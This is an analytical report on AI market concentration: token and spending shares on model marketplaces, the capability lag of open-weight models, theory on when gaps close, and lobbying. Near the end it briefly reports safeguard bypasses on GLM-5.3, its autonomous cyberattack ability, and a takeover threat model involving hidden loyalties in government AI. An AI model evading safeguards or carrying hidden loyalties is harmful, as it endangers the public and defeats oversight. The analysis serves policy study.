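The 2026 levels are better evidence than the trends. In that first week of 2024, open-weight models handled 91 percent of the requests, unlike in any other part of the AI market. Demirer and colleagues left out token use before January 2025 because volumes were so low. The 72 percent rise is therefore measured from one week in a tiny, unusual marketplace to one week in a much larger one. Some of it probably reflects businesses joining OpenRouter with the preference for closed models they had elsewhere.

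Data from a rival marketplace run by Vercel, a web-hosting company that routes requests from its customers' software to many developers' models, support this level of concentration. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), Anthropic received 65 percent of spending and handled 30 percent of tokens in July 2026, and its average price per token was 4.4 times that of all other developers combined. Anthropic's share alone puts the dollar HHI above 4,200, while the token HHI was between 1,800 and 2,000. Vercel values every request at the published list price, so its spending figures miss any discounts that large customers negotiate.

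Borri and colleagues' dollar result is compatible with the turnover that Demirer and colleagues found, although Borri and colleagues present it as a correction. Spending can become concentrated among fewer makers even as the leading makers change. In Borri and colleagues' own data, 92 percent of the top ten makers by dollars stayed on the list over four weeks, compared with 78 percent of the top ten by tokens. Over twelve weeks, the dollar list was slightly less stable, at 80 percent against 85 percent.

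Tokens are also a flawed unit. Each developer's software splits text in its own way, and some models write at much greater length than others, as OpenRouter warns on its rankings page. A coding assistant that takes many steps also sends the same long instructions and files back to the model at each step. By April 2026, such repeats made up two-fifths to a half of OpenRouter's tokens, and developers sell them at a steep discount. Counting requests avoids some of these problems but treats a one-line question and an hour's programming as equal. Counting dollars weights use by what customers will pay, so it is the best of the three measures for judging a developer's economic importance but the worst for judging its reach, because it leaves out free use.

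### Concentration by task

A customer who needs a translation may not care which model is best at programming, so the market might be several smaller ones. OpenRouter labels a sample of requests by subject. According to *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff of OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the sample is about 0.25% of prompts and comes from customers who agreed to this in return for lower prices. A Google program reads up to the first 1,000 characters of each prompt and assigns a subject.

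Using these labels, Demirer and colleagues found that the token HHI for 2025 was between 3,000 and 5,000 in many categories, including programming, health and marketing. In translation it approached 8,000, which means one maker had roughly 80 to 89 percent of the tokens. The index for all categories combined was much lower. They conclude that makers dominate particular uses but not the market as a whole.

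Some gap of this kind was bound to appear. If $w_c$ is category $c$'s share of all tokens, then

$$HHI_{\text{all}} \le \sum_c w_c \, HHI_c$$

because combining categories averages the shares before squaring them, and the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares. If one maker had all of translation, another had all of programming, and the two categories were the same size, each would score 10,000 and the whole market 5,000. Only the size of the gap is informative. The same arithmetic applies to regions or to separate marketplaces, which is why an analyst who draws a wide boundary will usually find less concentration.

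Demirer and colleagues also found that the index by model was close to the index by maker within each category. They infer that customers who use several models for one purpose often get them from the same maker. But close indices suggest the opposite. A maker with two models at 30 percent each adds 1,800 points to the index by model and 3,600 to the index by maker, so the two indices can only be close if each maker has one main model in the category.

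High concentration in a category doesn't reliably mean high prices. Translation was the most concentrated use on OpenRouter and among the cheapest, at 17 cents per million input tokens. Customers paid $1.40 for the same number of tokens for search engine optimisation, which means getting websites to rank higher in search results. Any general-purpose model can translate, so a leader that raised its price would probably lose customers quickly.

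The boundary between open-weight and closed models may matter more. Lisk (2026) estimated how customers substitute between models, using OpenRouter data from August 2025 to February 2026, and found that open-weight models compete mostly with each other, as do closed models. If closed models are a separate market, OpenRouter's dollar index understates that market's concentration. Closed models accounted for 85 percent of the spending in April 2026. Counting only that spending would raise the index from 3,436 to about 4,800 if the open-weight makers were all small.

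### The rise of open-weight and Chinese models in 2026

Chinese models' share of tokens on OpenRouter has risen since April. It averaged 11 percent in 2025, then stayed above 30 percent in every week from 8 February 2026 and peaked at 46 percent by July, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. Published figures imply a share of 48 percent for a week in mid-September (Yicai Global, *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, 2026), 50 percent in early October (Chu, *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, 2026) and 53 percent in the week to 22 November (Yicai Global, *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, 2026).

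The November article reports that, among the nine most-used models that week, Chinese models processed 111 trillion tokens and American models 19 trillion. The marketplace processed 210 trillion tokens in total, and nobody has assigned the other 80 trillion to a country. Even if all of them went to American models, Chinese models would still have led by 111 trillion to 99 trillion. So Chinese models led that week, but the size of their lead is unknown.

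Chinese and American makers had about equal shares of requests on OpenRouter. On the company's own chart for the week beginning 19 October, DeepSeek had 26.5 percent of requests, another maker (almost certainly Google) 20.1 percent, OpenAI 18.5 percent, the Chinese developer Z.ai 10.7 percent and Anthropic 5.5 percent. The Chinese makers on the chart had about 46 percent in total and the three American ones 44 percent. Heavy use of Chinese models for long, repetitive jobs would explain why their share of tokens is so much higher.

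Chinese makers' success has also made token use more concentrated. Two DeepSeek models handled 80 of the 210 trillion tokens in the November week, or 38 percent. Together with the other models that Yicai Global names, they put the HHI at 1,520 or more, compared with 1,509 in January 2024. The 26 percent fall that Borri and colleagues found therefore seems to have reversed completely within seven months, although the comparison is rough because OpenRouter's public rankings exclude requests that customers keep private.

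Tokens sometimes can't be attributed to a maker. OpenRouter's third most-used model in the thirty days to late October was "Space Bunny Alpha", with 47 trillion tokens, and its maker was listed only as "stealth". Developers sometimes test models anonymously before release. Demirer and colleagues describe an earlier case, "Optimus Alpha", which turned out to be OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Two of the ten most-used models in one week of late October were also free, which helps them in a ranking by tokens but not in one by dollars.

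Most of the leading Chinese models have open weights, so the open-weight share rose as well. Aubakirova and colleagues put it at roughly a third of OpenRouter tokens in late 2025, and Demirer and colleagues at about a quarter in December. It reached 48 percent in April 2026. (Borri and colleagues attribute a figure of about 48 percent to Demirer and colleagues, whose paper gives no figure above 45 percent.) Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, calculated 69 percent for one week around the start of June, counting only tokens that OpenRouter attributes to a named model.

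Open-weight models also gained share among Vercel's customers, from a lower start. They rose from 11 percent of tokens in April to 29 percent by June, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), and reached a record 62 percent on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Their share of spending stayed below 4 percent until June and then more than doubled to 8.6 percent in July. Nearly all of that increase went to Z.ai and another Chinese developer, Moonshot, whose new models cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's.

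For most of this period, the makers whose share of tokens grew gained hardly any revenue. DeepSeek's share of Vercel's tokens rose from under 1 percent to 17 percent in May, while its share of spending stayed near 1 percent, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026). Open-weight makers first took a noticeable amount of revenue in July, but one month is too little to call a trend.

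### How many customers use more than one supplier?

Seven in ten OpenRouter accounts have used at least two companies' models. This suggests that customers could leave a supplier that raised its prices, though closer measures of the same behaviour are less reassuring.

Demirer and colleagues found in the Azure records that the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to nearly 50 percent in mid-2025. But for most of these firms, a single model still accounted for over 90 percent of use. The researchers think the firms were mainly trying out alternatives, which seems the most likely explanation.

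The Azure data can overstate or understate multihoming. Azure sold mostly OpenAI's models in those years, so a firm that used two versions of GPT counted as multihoming although it had only one supplier, while a firm that used one version of GPT on Azure and Claude on Amazon's cloud did not count. The 2026 journal version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, uses only OpenRouter data, and its abstract does not include multihoming among the main findings.

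Borri and colleagues' data show the same pattern for individual applications. In April 2026, only 36 percent of the applications on OpenRouter used two or more models, slightly fewer than in January 2025, and the median application sent all its tokens to one model. A developer who runs several programs, each built around a different model, can have several suppliers on one account even though each program has only one.

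A customer that relies on one main supplier may still be able to switch to another. Lindy, an American start-up, moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive said the switch saved millions. Vercel says that changing models on its service takes one line of code. Among teams that ran more than 10 million tokens in both June and July 2026, three-quarters moved at least a tenth of their use to different models. High-volume workloads used more than 30 models on average, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*.

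Customers who watch prices closely should react most strongly to price differences when several companies host identical copies of an open-weight model. Demirer and colleagues found that a host whose price was 1 percent higher processed about 1.1 percent fewer tokens, a mild response for identical goods. Borri and colleagues did the same calculation with more detailed data and found no clear response. Neither result shows conclusively how sensitive customers are to price, because OpenRouter's software often picks the host automatically and hosts may raise prices when they are busy.

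Most new customers also leave quickly. Among accounts that tried one of five leading developers for the first time, the share still using that developer in the twelfth week ranged from 6 percent for Meta to 13 percent for Anthropic. A developer can therefore have many users in a given week but few who depend on it.

### What the marketplaces leave out

OpenRouter and Vercel record only the traffic that passes through them, which excludes requests that customers send directly to a developer, models that companies run on their own computers, sales through the big cloud services, and every consumer chatbot. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate that OpenRouter has just under 1 percent of the market for running models. Azure alone processed 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025, about as many as OpenRouter handled in nearly all of that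 year. OpenRouter's traffic has since grown, from about 100 trillion tokens a month in May 2026 to 210 trillion a week in November, so its share is probably well above the 2 percent that Borri and colleagues estimated in the spring.

OpenRouter's users are also unusual. Demirer and colleagues describe the typical customer as a young company building apps. Programming accounted for nearly half of the platform's tokens in late 2025, and roleplay, meaning conversations with fictional characters, for about 15 percent. This mix of uses makes it hard to accept Aubakirova and colleagues' description of the platform as representative of how people use language models.

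The bias matters because token use seems to be much more concentrated in the world at large than on OpenRouter. Google said in 2026 that it was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, and Borri and colleagues put the world total at 5 to 7 quadrillion. Google would then have had between 46 and 64 percent of the world's tokens. That share alone would make the HHI at least 2,100, nearly double the figure for OpenRouter that April. The world total is a rough estimate, though, and Google's count may include models that it runs for other developers.

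Consumer chatbots are the largest omission, and a few products account for most of their use. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) reports estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb of visits to chatbot websites. ChatGPT had 56.4 percent of visits in September 2026, down from 71.8 percent in October 2025. Google's Gemini had 25 percent and Claude 9.6 percent. The HHI fell from about 5,400 to about 3,900 over those eleven months, although the number of visits to ChatGPT rose slightly between January and September.

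Adding mobile apps makes the market look far more concentrated. *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reports an analysis by the marketing agency Graphite, which combined Similarweb's website and app data for July to September 2026. ChatGPT had 81.4 percent of AI assistant traffic, Claude 6.8 percent and Gemini 5 percent. These shares give an HHI of about 6,700. Graphite counted 61 billion visits to ChatGPT in September, compared with 5.9 billion for its website alone, so about nine-tenths of its traffic seems to come from apps.

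A third way to measure concentration is to count users. According to Kantrowitz (2026), in *New Data*, ChatGPT's share of daily US chatbot app users fell from 69 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent a year later, while Gemini rose to 25 percent and xAI's Grok to 15 percent. One in five chatbot users had at least two apps by the end of 2025, compared with one in twenty at the end of 2023. Someone who opens Gemini once a day counts the same as someone who opens ChatGPT thirty times, which is probably a large part of why ChatGPT's share is much lower by users than by visits.

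All of these counts put consumer chatbots well above the American merger threshold of 1,800. They are less reliable about which company is second. Counts of visits miss people's use of Microsoft's Copilot inside Windows and Office, and much of their use of Google's AI. Graphite found that AI-written summaries appear in 62 percent of American Google searches. People who read these summaries use Google's model without opening a chatbot.

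### Who can withdraw the service

Usage is a good guide to how many people a model reaches. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, so a change in how it answers questions about an election or an illness affects more people than the same change in any model on OpenRouter. Shares of tokens or spending can also indicate dependence, when a customer sends nearly all its work to one model and would need time to switch.

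Token shares do not show whether a government or anyone else can cut customers off. In June 2026, export controls took Claude Fable 5, then one of Anthropic's strongest models, out of service for three weeks. When it came back to Vercel's marketplace on 1 July, daily use returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it that month had not used it before. Most previous customers had apparently switched to something else or not yet returned.

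A high share can also exaggerate an open-weight maker's control. If DeepSeek stopped serving its models tomorrow, other companies could keep running their downloaded copies. Demirer and colleagues found 14 open-weight models with at least ten hosts each in late 2025. Customers of those models could switch hosts within minutes. Another 137 had only one host, so a shutdown would interrupt service until someone else with enough chips started serving the model. Most closed models also had a single host, usually the maker itself, and no other company could take over without the maker's permission.

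## How large is the leading developers' capability lead?

A customer who loses access to a closed model can switch to the next-best one, but loses more the further behind that model is. Analysts measure this capability lead in four ways: the gap in test scores, the months others need to match the leader, the cost of matching it, and the number of developers within a given distance of it. On general tests in December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the closed models that anyone could buy. Other estimates made that year range from no lead to eight months.

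### Points and months

Leads in points come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A benchmark stops being useful once all the leading models score near the top, so analysts combine many of them into an index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, because it puts models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323.

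A gap of 31 points means little without a comparison. Epoch AI gives one for its own index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 8 points on average, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Points from different indices can't be compared. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, that put the best open-weight model only three points behind the leader in September. Mozilla used a different Artificial Analysis index, which Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt with other tests.

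A lead is easier to interpret in months. Raschka took each open-weight model's score, found the first closed model on public sale that had reached it, and counted the days between the two releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level. By 3 December the delay was 93 days, although neither model had changed. The delay grows until the next open-weight model appears, so a delay measured at release is shorter than the one customers face afterwards.

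This method also measures only the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. If the leader has just made a large jump, the follower may need much longer than that to reach the leader's current level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June, was 3.4 months behind because it matched GPT-5.4. But Claude Fable 5 was already nine points ahead of both. On Raschka's figures, an open-weight model had passed Fable 5 by 4 November, 148 days (almost five months) after Fable 5's release.

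### Why the delays conflict

Three estimates of the delay for GLM-5.2 differ. One comes from yaroslavvb's index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), used 70 short cybersecurity tasks and some longer simulated attacks on computer networks. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, used four benchmarks of programming, web research and other work that models do over many steps on their own.

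| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched or passed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cybersecurity tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Agent benchmarks (Cloutier and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |

How far open-weight models lag behind the leading models depends on the skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the delay at about seven months on a visual reasoning test in which models follow the assembly of IKEA furniture. Both delays are longer than the four months Epoch AI found on its general index in May.

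Results also depend on who picks the tests. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 with results on 35 benchmarks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted 12 on which it beat Claude Fable 5 and 19 on which it beat GPT-5.6 Sol. It also took first place on a popular coding leaderboard within hours, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Cloutier and colleagues thought it might outscore Fable 5 on their own benchmarks, but still preferred Fable for daily work. Raschka put it 95 days behind when its weights came out.

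Developers can train on tasks that closely resemble public benchmarks, which raises their models' scores without a matching gain in real ability. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models lagged by four to six months on nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on eight with private data. This is fairly good evidence that public benchmarks understate the lag.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government agency, found a similar difference for DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, DeepSeek presented the model as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI's own tests, some of them private, placed it near GPT-5, a lag of eight months. The Decoder suspects CAISI of having a political agenda. AISI's results fall in between, with a lag of five months on short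 cybersecurity tasks and more than seven on long ones.

Analysts also disagree about the trend. CAISI reports a widening gap between American and Chinese models, while the Artificial Analysis index shows a roughly constant one. Epoch AI's estimate of the gap for open-weight models rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. AISI's estimate for cybersecurity fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months.

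Cloutier and colleagues argue that the time open-weight models take to catch up halves with each era of models. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the paper treats as the start of the era of agents. These figures measure the time to match the first model of an era, not the distance to the current leader. OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average in the latest era, so about three more had probably appeared by the time Opus 4.5 was matched. The claim of halving also rests on only three eras, and the second drop is smaller if the era of agents starts with GPT-5.2, which open-weight models took six months to pass.

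Extrapolating such trends is risky. Mozilla estimated that the length of tasks open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, and that open-weight models are currently 4.4 months behind. At those rates, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in under a year. That seems unlikely, because followers make part of their progress by copying the leaders and could no longer do so once they caught up.

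Leads among the closed developers are short. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 held first place on the ECI for about a year after March 2023, and no model since has held it for much more than three months. This is partly because progress has sped up. The top score rose almost twice as fast in the last two years of Epoch AI's data as in the two before, so a rival needs fewer months to gain the same number of points.

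### The cost of matching the leader

A customer who can wait a few months pays much less for the same ability. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, AISI calculated a cost per task of $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and of $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These costs are based on the developers' list prices, which include profit margins and leave out discounts.

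Running an open-weight model without a hosting company is much harder. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla suggests using at least 64 AI chips to run it. Mozilla found that the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of the index, and the best that fits on a single chip 23 points below. A small organisation that wants its own copy is therefore much further behind than the usual estimate of three or four months.

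For a rival developer, the relevant cost is that of training an equally good model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how a company with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could keep up. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Epoch AI doubts that poorer companies invent better methods faster than the leaders, because testing new methods takes a lot of computing power. They can copy the leaders' methods, but the leaders can also copy theirs.

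Training on the leader's outputs, usually called distillation, helps followers more. It can be cheap. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models, though MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But the gains are uneven. A distilled version of R1 with about a fifth of its active parameters scored 93 percent on a mathematics benchmark, where the original scored 97, but 49 percent on a test of graduate-level science, where the original scored 72. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold disadvantage severalfold but does not remove it.

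### How many developers are close behind?

Counting the developers near the top shows whether the leader has one rival or many, but the count depends on the cutoff for "near". OpenAI ranked first in Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, with 159.4 points for GPT-5.5 Pro. Some models had no score yet, so counts based on these scores are minimums.

| Distance from the leader | Developers, including the leader | Total |
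|---|---|---|
| 3 points | OpenAI, Google | 2 |
| 5 points | Also Anthropic and Meta | 4 |
| 8 points | Also Moonshot | 5 |
| 10 points | Also Alibaba and Z.ai | 7 |

An analyst could fairly describe the same frontier as a contest between two companies or among seven. The order of the seven is uncertain because their margins of error all overlap. A count of frontier companies also treats a developer one point behind the leader the same as one level with it, and ignores the companies' size. It is a better guide to how many suppliers a customer could choose from than to how unequal those suppliers are.

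### When does a gap close?

Whether a lead lasts depends partly on how capability is measured. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simple contest between two developers that both benefit from better chips and algorithms, but only one of which keeps raising its spending. A 2025 paper from the same MIT group argued that "meek" models, trained on a fixed budget, would eventually perform about as well as frontier models. Its main example was validation loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The 2026 paper examines which measures this argument holds for.

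Both developers start with $C_0$ of effective compute, meaning the calculations used in training multiplied by gains from better methods. After $t$ years they have

$$C_{\text{fixed}} = (g_h g_a)^t\, C_0 \qquad C_{\text{growing}} = (g_h g_a g_i)^t\, C_0$$

where $g_h$ is the yearly improvement in computation per dollar, $g_a$ the improvement in algorithms and data, and $g_i$ the growth in spending. For an illustration, Fogelson and colleagues use 1.36, 2.8 and 3.0. The developer with the fixed budget then gains 3.8-fold each year and the other 11.4-fold.

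They consider any performance measure $P(C)$ that changes smoothly with compute and never falls as compute increases. It is a "meek" metric if, for every pair of growth rates $b > a > 1$ and every starting point $C_0$,

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \left[ P(b^t C_0) - P(a^t C_0) \right] = 0$$

On some metrics, the gap eventually vanishes even though one developer's compute grows faster forever. Every other such metric is called "mighty", and on a mighty metric the gap may grow without limit or settle at a constant size.

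**Every metric with an upper limit is meek.** On a test scored from 0 to 100 percent, for example, both developers' scores keep rising but can't pass 100, so each approaches some final value. That value is the same for both, because the slower developer eventually reaches every level of compute that the faster one had earlier. The gap between their scores is never larger than the distance from the slower developer's score to that value, so it shrinks to zero.

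**A metric with no upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than $\log \log C$.** The exact condition is

$$\lim_{C \to \infty} \frac{P(C)}{\log \log C} = 0$$

The logarithms of the two developers' compute are roughly $t \log b$ and $t \log a$. The difference between them keeps growing, but their ratio stays at $\log b / \log a$. Taking the logarithm again turns this fixed ratio into a fixed difference, so on a metric equal to $\log\log C$ the gap between the developers stays at $\log(\log b / \log a)$, which is about 0.6 for the growth rates above.

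The proof extends this to other metrics by treating the gap as a slope multiplied by a distance. On the $\log\log C$ scale, the distance between the two developers settles at about 0.6, so the gap vanishes exactly when the slope of $P$ on that scale falls to zero. This happens exactly when $P$ becomes negligible compared with $\log\log C$. The theorem also requires the slope eventually to move in only one direction, because otherwise a metric could stall for long periods and then jump, reopening the gap each time.

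In practice the condition is very strict, because $\log\log C$ grows so slowly. Going from $10^{25}$ to $10^{50}$ calculations raises it by only 0.69. Almost any unlimited measure that a customer would care about grows faster, so the gap on that measure persists. Chess has both unlimited and limited measures. A program's strength rating can in principle rise forever, but its chance of beating the human world champion cannot exceed 100 percent, and a program on a cheap smartphone now gets close to that.

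### Ninety-nine percent or 99.9 percent?

Suppose one model gets 99 percent of the steps in a job right and another gets 99.9 percent. The gap is 0.9 points, but the better model makes ten times fewer errors. If errors are independent, the number of steps a model can complete with probability $q$ is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{-\ln q}{\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error rate per step. For an even chance of finishing, the weaker model can manage about 69 steps and the better one about 690. A programmer who checks every short answer would hardly notice the difference. One who hands over a whole project would find one model useful and the other useless.

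The two units also give opposite trends. By a standard estimate, halving a model's errors takes about 90 times as much training compute. If both developers reach 99 percent accuracy at the same moment and then increase their compute at the rates above, their accuracy changes as follows.

| Years later | Growing budget | Fixed budget | Gap in points | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% | 0 | 1 |
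| 6 | 99.9% | 99.72% | 0.18 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 99.99% | 99.92% | 0.07 | 8 |
| 18 | 99.999% | 99.98% | 0.02 | 23 |

The gap in points peaks at about 0.22 after three and a half years and then closes, while the ratio of errors keeps growing. Both columns describe the same models, so whether the gap is forecast to close or widen depends on the unit used. These dates illustrate the mathematics and are not a forecast. Real developers also reduce errors in other ways, such as letting models reason for longer.

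The delay in months also widens, whichever test is used. At these growth rates, the developer with a fixed budget advances along the same path at 55 percent of the other's speed, so after ten years it is four and a half years behind. By then, their scores could be almost equal on a test with an upper limit.

### Limits of the result

The theorems describe the very long run. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the gap on a meek metric grows before it shrinks, and that it may not start shrinking for many years. For a government making a decision in 2027, the gap could keep growing for the whole period that matters.

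Z.ai, Moonshot and Meta also raise their spending, and the delay for open-weight models has stayed within a few months instead of widening steadily. A follower that always has a tenth of the leader's compute therefore describes these rivals better than one with a fixed budget. At 11.4-fold yearly growth, such a follower would always be about eleven months behind. The actual delay of around four months corresponds to only a 2.3-fold disadvantage in effective compute. By this rough calculation, copying and distillation recover about a factor of four, which fits Epoch AI's guess of "several".

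Leaders may also keep their best methods secret, but the model gives both developers the same progress in algorithms. Secrecy would delay convergence but not prevent it, provided the follower still benefits from some shared progress. The theorems also don't apply when the reward depends on rank. If a government gives a contract to whichever AI model scores highest, the leader wins even when its advantage is a hundredth of a point.

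Fogelson and colleagues expect frontier ability to spread widely in some fields and stay with a few wealthy developers in others. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the theorems in which fields it will spread, because they show only what follows once someone has decided what is valuable in a field.

### What a public lead leaves out

Public indices only include models that testers can use, so a developer's real lead may be longer. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. The correction is simple in principle:

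$$\text{private lead} = \text{public delay} + \text{leader's holding time} - \text{follower's holding time}$$

Holding time is the period between the end of training and release. Cloutier and colleagues estimate it at 218 days for GPT-4 and 114 days for Claude Fable 5, assuming that Fable 5's underlying model finished training in mid-February 2026. Amazon's Ergo reached Fable 5's level 175 days after Fable 5's release. Measured from the end of Fable 5's training to the end of Ergo's, the lag would be about 289 days minus Ergo's holding time. Outsiders don't know these dates for most models, so the correction is usually a guess.

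Developers also release some models only to selected customers. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, describe how their employer, Anthropic, did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic considered it the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without help, and gave it to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. A restricted release gives the chosen customers an advantage that an index of public models may not record. It can also lengthen the developer's lead, since rivals can't easily distil a model they can't use.

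Average scores also don't show whether a model can finish a task. AISI's simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. An attacker who needs to reach the end gets little from a model that stops there. When only the leaders can finish a task, they have a monopoly on it even if the gap in average scores is small.

Such a monopoly ends as soon as a follower crosses the threshold, no matter how far ahead the leader is by then. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own, five months after Mythos Preview's announcement. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI tested the model separately and found that it could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update,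 for about $1,000 per attack.

### Can a lead of a few months give lasting power?

The strongest reason to think so is that a lead might compound. In *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Hadshar argues that the first developer to automate AI research could set off a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems. Competitors might start the same process later but be too far behind to catch up.

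Suppose the leader automates AI research four months before its closest rival, and that automated research is ten times as fast. When the rival reaches the same point, the leader has made forty months' worth of progress at the old speed. An index of delays would show the same four-month lead as before, although the gap in capability is ten times as large.

In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that AI's help with research was perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing, and that this would probably change within a few years. Because leading developers can run more copies of the best models, their lead could then grow even if their advantage in chips did not. How much it grows depends on whether research is limited mainly by ideas and labour, which AI can supply, or by computing power for experiments. If computing power is the main limit, a tenfold speed-up in research is unlikely, and the developers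 with the most chips gain more than the one that happens to be first.

Cloutier and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that no method stays secret for long because rivals study each new model, work out how its developer built it and train on its outputs. Hadshar also lists reasons a lead might not last. The feedback loop might never start, or it might stop early enough for others to catch up. Progress might also depend less on expensive training runs and more on running models for longer, which would let more companies compete.

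Experience from 2023 to 2026 suggests that rivals catch up with the leading developers, but it isn't conclusive because people did most of the research in those years. If AI takes over that work, past delays in catching up may be a poor guide to future ones.

A lead could also matter without compounding if its owner could use it to do something irreversible before rivals caught up. Hadshar's examples include hacking many military AI systems at once, building hidden loyalties into systems that governments later adopt, and growing richer than the rest of the world combined. A cyberattack might take days or weeks, so a lead of three months could be enough. Outgrowing the world economy would take years of monopoly, and no recent lead has lasted nearly that long. Hidden loyalties would work only if governments bought the systems and failed to detect them. Hadshar accepts that very good AI does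 not automatically put anyone in charge of an institution, and that whoever seized one institution would still be far from dominance.

A short lead is commercially valuable if the same companies keep renewing it. Closed providers received 96 percent of spending on models at OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to a Linux Foundation figure that Tom's Hardware cites. Yet Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were only about three months behind. Many customers evidently pay a large premium for the newest capabilities. But closed developers also compete with one another, and none has kept the top model for long since GPT-4.

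AISI sees even a short lead as useful because the delay gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. It estimates that defenders have four to seven months.

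## How can political influence be measured?

A capability lead is worth less if a government can take the leader's best model off the market, as the United States did to Anthropic for three weeks in June 2026. Companies spend money to prevent such decisions and to shape the rules in general. Of the measures analysts use to track the resulting influence, lobbying and election spending are the easiest to count. Access to officials, a government's dependence on a supplier and the effect on laws are more direct measures of influence, but there is much less evidence for them.

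### Lobbying

In the United States, companies that employ lobbyists report their spending to Congress every quarter. Each report lists the bills the lobbyists worked on and the agencies they contacted, but gives only one total for all subjects. Nobody outside Meta, for example, can tell how much of its total went to AI and how much to child safety or taxes. *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms* (2026) gives the totals for eight companies with large AI businesses.

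| Company | Lobbying, April to June 2026 ($ million) | Share of the eight |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.99 | 26% |
| Amazon | 4.36 | 19% |
| Google | 3.57 | 16% |
| Microsoft | 2.69 | 12% |
| Oracle | 2.00 | 9% |
| Anthropic | 1.97 | 9% |
| Nvidia | 1.25 | 5% |
| OpenAI | 1.20 | 5% |

The four largest spenders account for 72 percent of the eight companies' spending (CR4), and the HHI is about 1,620, equivalent to six equal spenders. The minimum HHI for eight companies is 1,250, so their spending is not far from evenly split. Together they spent $23 million, more than the $19.7 million that the eight largest American defence contractors spent in the same quarter.

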